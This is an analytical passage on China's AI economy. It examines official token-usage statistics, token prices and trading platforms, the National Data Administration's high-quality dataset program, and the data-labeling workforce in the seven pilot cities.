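The same document sets a more ambitious goal of raising the number of tokens per kilowatt-hour from 5 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030. Cutting PUE to 1.35 would raise that number by less than 4 percent. The rest of the fourfold gain has to come from better chips and software, or from models that need less calculation per token. At the 2025 rate, the factory's 1.4 trillion tokens a day would take 280,000 kilowatt-hours, a steady load of about 12 megawatts.

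The cache hit rate, the share of input for which the factory can reuse stored results, was 83 percent in the agent example. A high rate saves money and shortens the wait for the first token, but it depends on the customers as much as on the factory. Agents that resend a long history produce many more hits than people who ask short, unrelated questions. Comparing two factories fairly therefore requires running the same set of requests on both. The open-source benchmark that accompanied the Beijing factory's launch may help.

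These measures also conflict, since serving more users at once raises throughput but tends to make each user wait longer. None of them measures answer quality, and a small, weak model can beat a large one on throughput and speed. A graded standard would therefore have to compare services running the same model, or also test their answers, for a high grade to be much use to a buyer.

### How many tokens China uses

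The official statistic for national use is called *diaoyongliang*, or "call volume," and English-language reports often write of "token calls." It counts the tokens that models process. The number of requests is far smaller, since one request can involve thousands of tokens. Officials have given these daily averages:

| Date | Tokens a day | Increase since previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | |
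| Early 2025 | just over 1 trillion | about 10 times |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | nearly 100 times |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | 1.4 times |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | about 3.6 times |

The figures for 2025 and March 2026 appear in an article from the Fujian Provincial Government, and Xing gives the early 2024 figure. The June figure, which Xinhua attributes to the NDA, seems to be the latest national count. EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) reports that a Tencent executive was still citing a figure of over 500 trillion in late October, which he dated to July.

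China used about 21.1 quadrillion tokens in 2025. The Chinese original, a CCTV report by Liu and Liu (2026) titled *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿*, gives the total as 21,100 *wanyi* (trillion). CGTN reported about 2,110 quadrillion, which is 100 times too high. That would mean 5,780 trillion tokens a day, but the daily figure had reached only 100 trillion by the end of the year.

The corrected total averages 58 trillion a day, which is still surprisingly high. Officials described the growth in 2025 as exponential, but constant exponential growth in daily use from 1 trillion to 100 trillion would average only about 21 trillion (99 trillion divided by the natural logarithm of 100). Even linear growth would average only about 50 trillion. Either use jumped early in the year and then slowed, or the annual total covers kinds of use that the daily figures leave out. *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告*, by the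 market research firm iiMedia Research, puts the 2025 total at 24,619 trillion. That is reasonably close, but the firm may have started from the official figures.

Some of the jump between March and June 2026 is surely real. The developer MiniMax said its models used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, Huxiu reported, and Tencent's Hunyuan 3 drew 68 times as many in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). But a broader definition of token use could also have raised the count. Google publishes two counts of its own use, which Huxiu compared. Customers who reach Google's models through its API, the connection that lets other companies' programs use a model, account for about 27 trillion tokens a day. The total across all Google products, including search and its other services, is 107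 trillion, nearly four times as many.

Huxiu suspects that China's 500 trillion is a broad count of this kind. It also asks how ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, can account for 180 trillion a day, 36 percent of the national figure, when so many other Chinese companies run models on a large scale. Zhang told Xinhua that Beijing accounted for more than half of the national figure. ByteDance is based there, so the city's share may partly reflect where companies have their offices.

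The total of 500 trillion tokens a day works out to more than 350,000 for each of China's 1.4 billion people, which is more than anyone reads or writes. Most of the text must therefore be passing between programs, which fits An's account of agents and makes the total a poor measure of how many people use AI.

### The money

At an assumed price of 1 yuan per million tokens, the 21,100 trillion tokens used in 2025 would have brought in 21 billion yuan, or 0.3 percent of the data industry's 6.78 trillion yuan that year. At 140 trillion tokens a day, sales would be about 51 billion yuan a year, equal to 0.75 percent of the industry's 2025 total.

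Actual prices are both above and below 1 yuan per million tokens. In May 2026 China's three state-owned telecom companies started selling monthly token packages, betting that tokens would be the next thing they could bill for after mobile data, according to Semafor's *Chinese telecom giants plan to charge for AI tokens*. China Telecom charges households 9.9 yuan for 10 million tokens, 29.9 yuan for 40 million and 49.9 yuan for 80 million, People's Daily reported. These plans work out to 0.62 to 0.99 yuan per million. Its plans for developers and small businesses run from 39.9 yuan for 15 million tokens to 299.9 yuan for 150 million, according to TechNode's *China Telecom launches trial AI token subscription plans* (2026). Those work out to 2.00 to 2.66 yuan per million. Customers who don't use their whole allowance pay more for each token they use.

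The other two companies price differently. China Unicom's Shanghai branch offers one-person companies renewals from 1 yuan per million tokens, according to People's Daily. China Mobile's Hubei branch sells calls to the model, charging 7.9 yuan for 18,000 calls in the first month. That would be 0.44 yuan per million tokens if each call used 1,000 tokens, or less than 0.07 yuan if each used 6,700, the average in the agent example. In Beijing, one China Mobile customer pays about 60 yuan a month for an agent and 50 million tokens, bundled with a phone that runs in the cloud, according to Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026).

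List prices are a poor guide to average revenue, however, because a lot of use is free. People's Daily noted that readers might wonder why they should buy a package when they had never paid to chat with a model. Companies also run models for their own purposes, such as improving a search page, and nobody pays for those tokens directly. If the national count is broad, it includes both free and internal use.

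ByteDance's revenue gives a better idea of the average price. Huxiu cites a report by the business magazine Caixin that the company's large-model business was earning about $4 billion a year, or roughly 27 billion yuan, at the end of July. At 180 trillion tokens a day, or 65,700 trillion a year, that is about 0.41 yuan per million tokens. This figure averages paid use with any free and in-house use the company counts. The table applies this price and three others to the national totals.

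| Price per million tokens | Sales on 2025 use (billion yuan) | A year at 140 trillion a day | A year at 500 trillion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 yuan (ByteDance's average revenue) | 9 | 21 | 75 |
| 0.62 yuan (China Telecom, largest household plan) | 13 | 32 | 114 |
| 1 yuan (assumed) | 21 | 51 | 183 |
| 2.66 yuan (China Telecom, smallest developer plan) | 56 | 136 | 485 |

At these prices, token sales in 2025 would have been between 9 and 56 billion yuan, or 0.1 to 0.8 percent of the data industry's output of 6.78 trillion yuan. The prices date from mid-2026, though, and tokens cost more in 2025. By June, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had cut the price of its V4-Pro model to a quarter of its earlier level, Xinhua reported. Even at four times the highest price in the table, and with every token paid for, 2025 sales would have been about 3 percent of the industry's output.

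Token services are growing fast. MiniMax's annualized revenue rose from about $150 million in February 2026 to over $800 million in August, and Zhipu's reached $1 billion in July, according to Huxiu. Adding ByteDance's brings the total to $5.8 billion, or about 39 billion yuan. This total leaves out Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and it probably includes some sales abroad. The institute could reasonably report token services as a visible item for 2026, at perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the industry.

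What happens after that depends on prices. JPMorgan predicts that the number of tokens China uses to run AI models will grow about 370-fold between 2025 and 2030, Xinhua reported. Fang Lei, the chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, expects the cost of a token to fall to a thousandth of its present level within three years if the trend of the past year continues, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). If prices fell as far as costs, 370 times as many tokens would bring in less money than in 2025. Fang's forecast looks extreme, partly because the cost of electricity limits how far the cost of a token can fall. At Beijing's 2025 rate of 5 million tokens per kilowatt-hour and an assumed price of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the power for a million tokens costs 0.12 yuan, more than a quarter of what ByteDance earns per million tokens.

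### Tokens as something to trade

China gave the token an official name, *ciyuan*, in March 2026. Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, used the term in a speech at the China Development Forum and described tokens as "settlement units" that are "measurable, priceable, and tradable," according to Shijie Wang. The first character means "word." The second is also the character for the yuan, and Semafor's *China names AI tokens after the yuan* connects the choice with China's efforts to counter the dollar. But the character can also mean a basic unit, as in the Chinese word for neuron, so the name makes sense even without a monetary motive.

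At the expo in August, Liu described tokens as a yardstick for metering, pricing, trading and settling AI services, Xing reported. A common unit is meant to help money from AI users reach data suppliers. If a hospital pays for tokens from a medical model, the developer can see how much the model is used and can afford better medical data. In July the NDA spoke of encouraging a market consensus on "paying for high-quality data," according to 新华网. The agency's June plan for datasets includes token trading as something to explore.

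Local governments have started building platforms for trading tokens. In May 2026 Inner Mongolia opened one that provides access to models, matches buyers with sellers, and handles settlement, according to Xinhua. Guangdong followed on 30 July with a token trading and service center, which is also meant to unify standards and arrange third-party audits, according to Xing. Anhui encourages banks to offer "token loans." Among the state telecom companies, China Telecom has gone furthest, setting up a Token Ecosystem Alliance on the day it launched its packages, according to TechNode's *China's three telecom giants race into the AI token economy* (2026).

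It isn't obvious what people would trade on such a platform. A token exists only while a model is processing it, so a buyer can't store and resell it. But one company could sell another a claim on future service, such as the right to have a certain model process a billion tokens by December. Such claims might be useful because a firm that had bought too much could sell the excess, and a factory could sell capacity in advance to finance its servers.

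Such claims would be hard to trade while tokens lack a common standard. A model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token needs roughly ten times as much computation per token as one that uses 3 billion. Different tokenizers also split the same Chinese text differently. Some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even if each token is cheap. China Telecom charges developers at least twice as much per token as households.

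Hu Jianbo, whose institute published the data industry report, said a million tokens might be worth only a few yuan in general conversation but ten or even hundreds of times more in medicine or finance, Xing reported. If he is right, tokens can measure how much work a model does, but buyers cannot judge a price per token without knowing the model and the task. A contract could specify both, along with speed and the split between input and output, but each added condition would reduce the number of buyers and sellers for that contract.

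Shijie Wang argues that Beijing is defining and regulating tokens before a private market has matured. He writes that early rules have mostly covered who may take part, and that price supervision may come next. Official standards are still under discussion, but he expects them to become the benchmark for government purchases, state-owned companies' choice of cloud services, and industry certification. He also notes that China Telecom's alliance centers the industry and its standards on a state-owned company. A private developer might have to meet rules that a competitor helped write.

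The argument is stronger for trading than for sales. ByteDance, Zhipu and MiniMax were already selling billions of dollars' worth of tokens a year, so a retail market exists. There is much less evidence that companies want to resell tokens to each other, and the Inner Mongolia and Guangdong platforms are a top-down attempt to create that trade. China's government-backed data exchanges began in a similar way and struggled.

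Some early rules would help buyers whether or not trading grows. Customers can't easily check a supplier's token count, especially when the bill includes reasoning the supplier doesn't show, and the Guangdong center's audits could address that. National statistics need rules too, because a token that a Chinese model produces on an American company's server for a customer in a third country could be counted in any of the three countries' totals. Huxiu points out that Chinese models are beginning to reach foreign customers through American cloud companies such as Amazon, which share the revenue.

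## The national program of high-quality datasets

Hu Jianbo's expensive tokens, from medical and financial models, depend on data that developers can't simply collect from the internet. Hospitals, banks and factories hold most of it, in forms that are hard to train on. In February 2025 the NDA brought together 27 ministries and commissions to start turning such data into datasets, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *数据要素发展报告（2025年）* (2025). By August 2026 the NDA had counted more than 126,000 "high-quality datasets" nationwide.

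### What makes a dataset "high-quality"

A high-quality dataset has to be ready for training and make a model better. In August 2025, Technical Committee 609, the national committee for data standards, issued documents on how to build, format, classify and test such datasets. *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, a Jamestown Foundation article (Hoffman, 2026), reports that the documents describe quality in five dimensions: "large" scale, "robust" security, "correct" viewpoint, "good" results and "wide" application.

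Scale is a poor measure of quality, since another million pictures of undamaged parts would hardly help a model find cracks. The academy's own criteria are more useful. They include accuracy, completeness and timeliness, as well as whether the data covers all the necessary categories in reasonable balance. A collection of eye scans could be free of errors but come from a single make of camera, and a model trained on it might fail on scans from other makes.

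"Correct viewpoint" is a political condition. The documents bar discriminatory content and content that violates "socialist core values" or other people's rights. Hoffman argues that this builds the Communist Party's control into the definition of good data. That is a fair reading for general text, where the rule could exclude a news archive or a discussion forum, but the rule matters much less for pictures of metal parts.

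The same documents sort datasets by how specialized their knowledge is:

| Type of dataset | Typical sources | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Encyclopedias, internet platforms | Low |
| Industry general knowledge | Academic papers, industry reports, official documents | Low |
| Industry professional knowledge | An organization's internal business systems | High |

The national program concentrates on the two industry types. Wang Yiqun and Wang Yanqiong (王 and 王, 2026) reported in *“炼化”数据，给AI造燃料库*, a Zhejiang Daily article, that medicine, finance, manufacturing and government most need the professional type. So owners have the most reason to withhold the datasets that are in greatest demand.

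Officials started counting high-quality datasets before they had a common way to check quality. They had counted 35,000 by June 2025, two months before the committee issued its documents. That September, the China Academy of Industrial Internet's *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (2025) still described the concept of a high-quality industrial dataset as unclear and the grading standards as incomplete. The NDA was still calling for a uniform testing scheme in June 2026. For most of the 126,000 datasets, the label therefore probably rests on an assessment by the builder or a local official, and it is unclear how many builders tested whether their data improved a model.

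### An eye hospital's dataset

The Eye Hospital of Wenzhou Medical University, in Zhejiang province, was one of the first in China to build a high-quality dataset for eye care. Li Ming, a doctor at its clinical research center, explained the process to Wang and Wang.

The hospital had more than 20 kinds of examination and imaging equipment. The manufacturers used different connection standards, and most foreign brands kept their data formats closed, so each machine could only print its results on paper. Li's team connected machines to the hospital's systems when the manufacturer would open a port, and otherwise found another way to extract the data. The team took five years to connect over a hundred machines. The database covers 26 years and holds more than 22 million medical records, 8.5 billion data entries and 13 million images.

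The data still wasn't ready for training, because doctors describe the same condition in different words. The team drew up a standard set of fields for each disease, filled them in from the records, and labeled the records and test results. It also removed or masked information that could identify patients. After this work, the hospital had a dataset that a program could search and use in calculations.

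Wang and Wang's account of the hospital gives no score for a model trained on the data. Measuring the gain from the data would be fairly simple. A developer could train one copy of a model with the hospital's data and another without it, then test both on scans from a different hospital. The test patients must not appear in the training data, because training on a scan of one of a patient's eyes gives a model an unfair advantage on the other.

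Some other Zhejiang datasets have reached working models, though the evidence of improvement is weak:

- A provincial transport company used highway data to train a vision model that reportedly reduces secondary accidents, the crashes that follow an earlier one. Several other provinces have adopted it, but Wang and Wang give no accident rates.
- The technology company Tongdun trained a risk model on fraud data, and banks using it have blocked suspicious transfers worth something on the order of 10 million yuan. How much their previous systems would have blocked is unknown.
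- The appliance maker Robam built a dataset of recipes, ingredients and cooking records for a model that plans meals and guides cooks. Its sales of AI kitchen appliances rose 36 percent in 2025, to 2.35 billion yuan, but sales can rise for many reasons.

### Who builds, who pays and who gets access

Large organizations do much of the program's dataset building. In 2025 the NDA and 26 ministries chose 72 lead organizations and assigned 140 dataset projects, Gao reported. These organizations, called "chain leaders" in Chinese, are companies or institutions at the center of a supply chain that can bring their suppliers and customers into a project. State-owned enterprises are prominent in the program. The NDA's first list of 104 exemplary datasets included one from China Mobile for developing large models and one for inspecting the power plants of China Huadian, an electricity company, according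 to the Jiangsu government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset* (2025).

Local governments run their own programs. Zhejiang has 109 key projects. In 2025, the Shanghai Data Bureau invited applications for two-year pilots (*关于征集2025年上海市高质量数据集先行先试项目的通知*, 2025). Each pilot must develop automated tools for making data, use its dataset in a real application, and help test the new standards. The last two requirements are sensible because they make it harder to complete a project just by accumulating data.

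There seems to be no published figure for the total cost. The builder normally pays, sometimes with a local subsidy. The academy found that cleaning and labeling take up a large share of spending on data, while the benefits are hard to see and slow to arrive. It also found data holders reluctant to contribute, because ownership and security rules are vague and the rewards uncertain. A parts supplier, for instance, might worry that its largest customer would use its defect records to bargain down the price.

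On 29 April 2026 the NDA opened a trial version of a national dataset platform, which Hu's institute built and operates. Suppliers can publish datasets there and have them evaluated, users can search for them, and officials can monitor their construction. The platform is meant to be "physically distributed but logically centralized," so the data can stay on a hospital's or factory's own servers while the national system holds the catalog. Access depends on the holder, and a listing does not by itself entitle anyone to download the data.

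Hoffman points out that the Data Security Law requires China's data exchanges, where the NDA wants more datasets to be sold, to give data to the police and state security agencies on demand. She also expects the program to strengthen the social credit system, which shares records of how people and companies have met legal and financial obligations. One of the 104 exemplary datasets consists of public credit files, which supports her view.

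### What the counts imply

Officials have published five national totals since mid-2025. Hoffman cites the earliest, Gao cites December's, and Wang and Wang cite March's. Xinhua reported the June total in *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) and also reported August's.

| Date | Datasets | Volume (PB) | Average size (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 | 11.4 |
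| December 2025 | 100,000 | 890 | 8.9 |
| March 2026 | 116,000 | 960 | 8.3 |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 | 13.0 |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 | 14.4 |

In the second half of 2025 the number of datasets rose by 65,000, or about 350 a day. Builders can't have made all of these from scratch, given that the Wenzhou hospital needed five years just to connect its machines. Many must be older collections that somebody cleaned up, or simply reported, once the category existed. The increase is therefore a poor measure of new data, though finding useful data that already exists is cheaper than collecting it again.

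The pattern reversed between March and August, when the number of datasets rose by less than 9 percent and their volume rose by 89 percent. If the 10,000 new datasets accounted for all the extra volume, they would average about 86 terabytes each, ten times the earlier average. Existing datasets may instead have grown, or officials may have begun to count some very large archives.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences held more than 320 petabytes of scientific data at the end of 2025, according to Liu Yuanyuan's *“数据要素×”三年行动计划取得积极成效* (刘, 2026). That equals more than a third of the national volume of high-quality datasets at the time, and more than half of the increase between March and June 2026. It is unclear whether the national figure includes any of the academy's data.

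The total is far too large to be mostly text. At 4 bytes per token, 1,815 petabytes would come to about 450 quadrillion tokens. Developers have reported training large models on tens of trillions of tokens, and the datasets would hold about 9,000 times as much as a training set of 50 trillion. Ordinary records also take up little space. The 2.9 billion records that the Ministry of Transport has gathered through the national data-sharing platform fill only 76 terabytes, Liu Yuanyuan reported.

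Video fills space much faster. A factory camera recording at 5 megabits per second produces about 54 gigabytes a day, so the average dataset of 14.4 terabytes equals about nine months of footage from one camera. If the Wenzhou hospital's 13 million medical images averaged 1 megabyte each, they would take up 13 terabytes, close to the national average. The hospital spent years making its data useful, but an unattended camera could record the same volume in about eight months.

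The NDA does not seem to have published a breakdown by type of data. The closest substitute is a brokerage note, relayed without the broker's name in 中财网's *12万高质量数据集建成 AI数据要素重估加速* (2026), which attributes the recent growth mainly to industrial video, medical images and records of scientific experiments. The note is a weak source that recommended data companies to investors, but its explanation fits the arithmetic. Duplicates could also account for part of the volume, because a builder might store raw, cleaned and labeled copies of the same footage, or two hospitals might submit the same public images. The published counts don't show whether anyone removes these duplicates.

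The NDA's seven pilot cities for data labeling had labeled just over 119 petabytes by the end of June. Even if all of that went into high-quality datasets, it would make up less than 8 percent of the datasets' total volume. Other places also label data, and some data needs no labels, but experts have probably given most of the total little attention.

China can also have a huge amount of data and still lack the right data. *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* (李, 冯 and 黄, 2025) found that China's corpora, the text and other material used to train large models, fell short in both quantity and quality. More factory video would not fix those shortfalls.

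### The plan of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 the NDA issued a plan, *关于推进行业高质量数据集建设行动的实施方案* (国家数据局, 2026), that covers 19 established fields, from farming to public security, and five newer ones, including robots and self-driving vehicles. By the end of 2028 the agency wants "a range of" datasets validated in real applications, in the translation of People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026). It set no numerical target, which was probably wise. The count had more than tripled in a year, so a target would have been easy to meet and meeting it would have shown little.

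The plan is organized around the "data flywheel," a loop in which data from a model's use goes into the next round of training, as the inspectors' corrections do at the metal parts factory. The NDA wants builders to choose what data to collect based on real applications, and developers across whole industries to make full use of the data their models generate in use.

The loop works well only if somebody checks the right cases. Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 100,000 eye scans a year. The model flags 5,000 as possibly diseased, and doctors examine all of those, so every false alarm comes back as a correction. But it also misses 200 diseased eyes among the 95,000 scans it clears. Nobody looks at those scans again, so the misses never reach the training data, and the next version may repeat them. Rechecking 2,000 of the cleared scans at random would find only about four of the misses.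 Finding more would take many more checks, or a record of which patients came back later with the disease. Without these, using the model would mostly teach it to raise fewer false alarms.

The flywheel also works only if the data gets back to the developer. A hospital might object because the corrections contain its doctors' expertise, and a manufacturer might object because its competitors use the same model. The plan offers several ways to compensate them. A data holder could swap its data for someone else's or for the use of a model, or leave it with a trustee to manage. The NDA also wants lead organizations to form consortia with the companies around them, open datasets to their industry, and provide data services to smaller firms. Pan Feng, an official at Anhui's industry department, argued in *“三二一”路径推动高质量数据集建设* (潘, 2026) that consortia are essential because no single party has the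 data, the technology and a place to apply them. He is probably right about most industrial data, though a consortium can also make it easier for a dominant company to see its suppliers' records.

The NDA proposes to assess dataset quality by checking the data itself and then using feedback from models trained on it. It plans to build shared test sets for many industries and have evaluators use the same methods and tools, so that one evaluation would be accepted nationwide. It also wants government procurement and tenders to refer to the standards, which would give dataset builders a commercial reason to meet them. A shared test would also help buyers, provided that builders can't see the test set in advance and tailor their data to it.

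The agency also wants buyers to pay for good data. In July it described its next step as closing the loop on paid use of datasets, according to *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (吴 and 刘, 2026). The plan encourages subscriptions, made-to-order datasets and a gradual move from selling files to selling access or finished models. It also calls for exploring token-based pricing. Owners may try using datasets as loan collateral or turning them into securities, which seems premature while so few datasets have a sales record that a bank could use to value them.

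The NDA made several changes to its April draft, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (National Data Administration, 2026). The draft proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright," which would have let developers train on more works without permission. The final version calls for the orderly use of copyrighted works, with better arrangements for authorization and for sharing revenue. Trivium Tech's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) presents the revision as a sign that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in AI. The new wording is more consistent with the aim of paying for data, though, since developers have little reason to buy what they may use for free.

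The agency also added social credit to the list of fields. It dropped a warning to local governments against "blindly following the latest trend" and "low-level redundant construction" when setting up data-labeling zones. In the final version, the agency asks only for orderly development in suitable places.

### Signs of use and of waste

There is little public evidence that anyone uses the datasets. The national platform published just over 1,700 of them between April and August 2026, according to IT之家's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026). That is about 1.3 percent of the 126,000 datasets counted nationally, so an outside developer could find very few of them in the national catalog. But the platform was only four months old, and a hospital or factory may use its own data heavily without listing it, as Robam apparently did before it put its kitchen data on sale in Hangzhou.

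The August expo included a "data bazaar" for the first time, where 95 companies offered 253 products. Like most figures that officials publish, these measure supply. The NDA does not seem to have released download numbers, repeat-customer numbers, or audit results. The best figure on demand is Gao's report that the seven labeling cities helped develop 260 models in 2025, but there is no indication of how much the data improved them.

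The size of the market also suggests limited trade. Huanqiu's *推动模数共振,国家数据局提出加大对行业高质量数据集投入* (2026), citing figures from Accenture and other firms, put China's market for AI training datasets at 12.29 billion yuan in 2025. Spread over the 100,000 datasets counted at the end of that year, this would be about 120,000 yuan ($18,000) each, hardly enough to pay for five years of connecting hospital machines. The true average must be lower, because some of the money goes to data outside the national program.

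Complaints about the program come from both inside and outside the system. Wang and Wang, writing for a provincial Party newspaper, listed insufficient output, uneven quality and low use among the remaining problems. An unnamed researcher told them that missing standards and duplicate construction had long troubled the industry. In Zhu Yanran's *国家层面首次系统部署，六大行动引爆行业高质量数据集建设* (祝, 2026), Wei Liang, a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that companies developing industry models had no common measure for the data they built or bought, and that uneven data wasted training resources.

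None of them accused local officials of building datasets just to meet quotas, but the incentives point that way. The NDA publishes a new national total every few months, and local governments offer subsidies and select model projects, so reporting an old archive as a high-quality dataset can bring credit with little work. The academy recalled a similar problem in earlier digitization drives, when officials picked projects according to plan and ended up with "zombie applications" that nobody used. It hoped the Data Factor X program would avoid this by rewarding teams that solve practical problems.

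Officials have responded by talking more about demand. At a meeting it held in Xiamen in November 2026, the NDA said model companies no longer ask whether there is data but whether there is enough of the right data at high quality, 新华网 reported. It told builders to start from a real application and define the need, then clean, label and test the data. The Wenzhou hospital did the reverse and collected everything first. Starting from a need should reduce waste, but it can miss uses that nobody has thought of yet, and a rich archive of eye scans may well have some.

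The city of Beijing already publishes lists of the datasets developers want. Its third list of 2026, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (北京市经济和信息化局, 2026), opens with data for robots and for models of the physical world. One request is for first-person video of hands handling objects. Another is for recordings of people and robots at work in factories, hotels and homes, with 99 percent of the labels correct and all faces obscured.

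## Data labeling and training data for robots

A labeler can meet Beijing's requirement that 99 percent of labels be correct and still produce useless data. If one metal part in 10,000 has a crack, someone who marked every part as sound would be right 99.99 percent of the time but would miss every crack.

Data labeling means adding the tags, answers or ratings that a model learns from. In the simplest jobs, a worker draws a box around a cat in a photograph, transcribes a recording and notes the speaker's mood, or labels a news story as sports or technology. These examples come from Red Net, a news site in Hunan province. Zhang Wei, a professor at Zhejiang University, told Zhejiang Daily that AI can now do most of this basic work.

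More of the remaining work is judging what models produce. Zhang Rui, a new employee at a labeling company in Zhejiang, watches videos made by a well-known model and scores their camera movement, lighting, color and physics. She flags faults such as stiff faces, and engineers use her marks to improve the model. A doctor at a large Hangzhou hospital told the same newspaper that labeling anonymized records, scans and test results was like interpreting them again and explaining them to a model instead of a patient.

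Developers use expert work in two main ways. For example, they can train a model to imitate a doctor's good answers to medical questions. They can also have the doctor rank several of the model's answers, train a second model to predict her rankings, and then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. The latter method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped turn language models into chatbots.

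Experts are expensive, but suppliers argue that they are worth the money. Liu Yuntao, who runs the Hangzhou labeling company Jinglianwen, said that one terabyte of data might take a model from zero to 60 percent of the desired ability, while going from 90 to 91 percent might take a petabyte of high-quality data, a thousand times as much. His numbers are illustrative, and his company sells labeling. DeepSeek's example is more convincing because the company is spending its own money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, recently told investors that half of its core researchers were labeling data.

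### From instructions to payment

Peng Yadong labels road scans in Guiyang for the company Benyuan Zhishu, according to the news site 环球网. A laser scanner on a car measures the distance to thousands of surrounding points, and software displays these points as a cloud. Peng draws a box around each car, pedestrian and stone bollard so that a self-driving system can learn to recognize them.

A labeling job normally starts with written instructions. The customer lists the objects to label and explains how tightly the boxes should fit and whether a cyclist and a bicycle need one box or two. The customer always misses some cases, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, so a few people usually label a small batch first and the customer revises the instructions.

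In the first pass, a worker draws every box from scratch or corrects boxes that a model has proposed. Correcting is faster, but the worker may overlook a pedestrian that the model missed. A second worker then reviews the scan, or labels it again without seeing the first worker's boxes. Independent labeling costs about twice as much, so companies often reserve it for a sample of scans.

To compare two boxes, software divides the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose two workers each draw a box 4 meters long and 2 meters wide around a car seen from above, but one places it 20 centimeters further forward. The boxes share 7.6 of the 8.4 square meters they cover, which gives a score of 0.90. For a pedestrian whose box is half a meter on each side, the same shift gives a score of 0.43. A single pass mark for all objects would therefore be too low for cars or too high for pedestrians.

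Categories need a different measure, because two people can agree by luck. Suppose two inspectors each examine 1,000 suspicious pictures of metal parts. They both see a crack in 20 pictures and no crack in 950, and they disagree about the other 30, with each inspector reporting a crack in half of those. They agree on 97 percent of the pictures. But each calls only 3.5 percent of the parts cracked, so they would agree on 93.2 percent even if they assigned their labels at random. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the actual agreement and divides by the most that the inspectors could have gained over chance:

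(0.970 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932) ≈ 0.56

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so 0.56 is mediocre. A supervisor would review the 30 disputed pictures, settle them with a senior inspector and perhaps rewrite the instructions. Even high agreement wouldn't prove that the labels are right, since both inspectors may have learned the same mistake.

Workers are usually paid after a reviewer checks their labels. At an assumed rate of 0.1 yuan per accepted box, a worker who drew 2,000 boxes in a day would earn 200 yuan. If the reviewer rejected 10 percent, the worker would lose 20 yuan or have to redo 200 boxes without extra pay. Piece rates like this discourage carelessness, but workers also lose income when a customer's vague instructions lead to rejected boxes.

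### The seven cities and their workers

In May 2024 officials chose Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong to build the first national data labeling bases. By the end of June 2026 the seven cities employed about 140,000 people to label data, Xinhua reported. They had labeled 119 petabytes by then, up from just over 85 in December 2025, according to Gao.

That is about 240 gigabytes per worker, or 2 gigabytes per working day. An ordinary factory camera recording at 5 megabits per second produces 2 gigabytes of video in about 50 minutes. A doctor who spent a day grading written answers might produce less than a megabyte. A city's reported output could therefore fall sharply if it moved from street video to medical reasoning, even though the work became more valuable.

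Changsha's data labeling base consists of one general site and seven specialized ones, including sites for video, maps, manufacturing and health care. Zhou Juanping, the head of the city's data bureau, told Red Net that some of her colleagues had been nervous about taking on the project. The city had factories that produce industrial data and more than 830,000 university students. An Anhui labeling company that opened an office there said it had plenty of orders but not enough skilled workers.

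Changsha says it has 93 labeling firms, has trained 25,000 people and has generated more than 12 billion yuan in "related output." The output figure needs caution because it works out to nearly 130 million yuan per firm and exceeds the market research company IDC's estimate for AI data services in the whole country. "Related output" presumably includes a lot of business from the labelers' customers or suppliers.

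The central government wants to move data labeling upmarket. Analysts at Georgetown's CSET wrote in their introduction to *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries*, the center's translation of the 2024 labeling policy, that Beijing seemed to imagine a high-tech industry of educated workers, in contrast to a cottage industry of "often poorly educated, poorly paid" annotators. They also noted that the policy named no particular labeling technology to invest in.

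Cheap labor still matters to employers. Benyuan Zhishu opened its Guiyang branch in July 2025, hired 300 people in about half a year and planned to have more than 1,000 by the end of 2026. Its manager, Tian Shiwei, praised Guizhou's plentiful workers and moderate labor costs. The province isn't one of the seven bases, but CCTV News reported that it had more than 16,000 people in data collection and labeling by August 2026, up from just over 10,000 the previous December.

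Officials publish the number of labeling jobs but do not seem to publish their pay. The closest figure is for a related job. Companies advertise about 20 yuan an hour, or 200 yuan a day, for people to wear sensors while doing ordinary tasks, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. At the daily rate, 22 days of work a month would pay 4,400 yuan, about $650. Doctors and lawyers who label data must earn far more, so an average for all labelers would hide a wide gap in pay.

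Independent reporting on the workers is scarce, and the best of it concerns people who train robots. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the news organization Rest of World, which described hundreds of young workers at a Shanghai startup spending their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. SiliconANGLE called this "rather bleak." Officials at another training site told the South Korean outlet Digital Today that some instructors repeat the same movements for eight hours a day. State media, by contrast, interview trainers who hope to be good teachers. Both the bleak and the hopeful accounts may be true, but neither reports turnover, injuries or wages, which would be more informative about the job.

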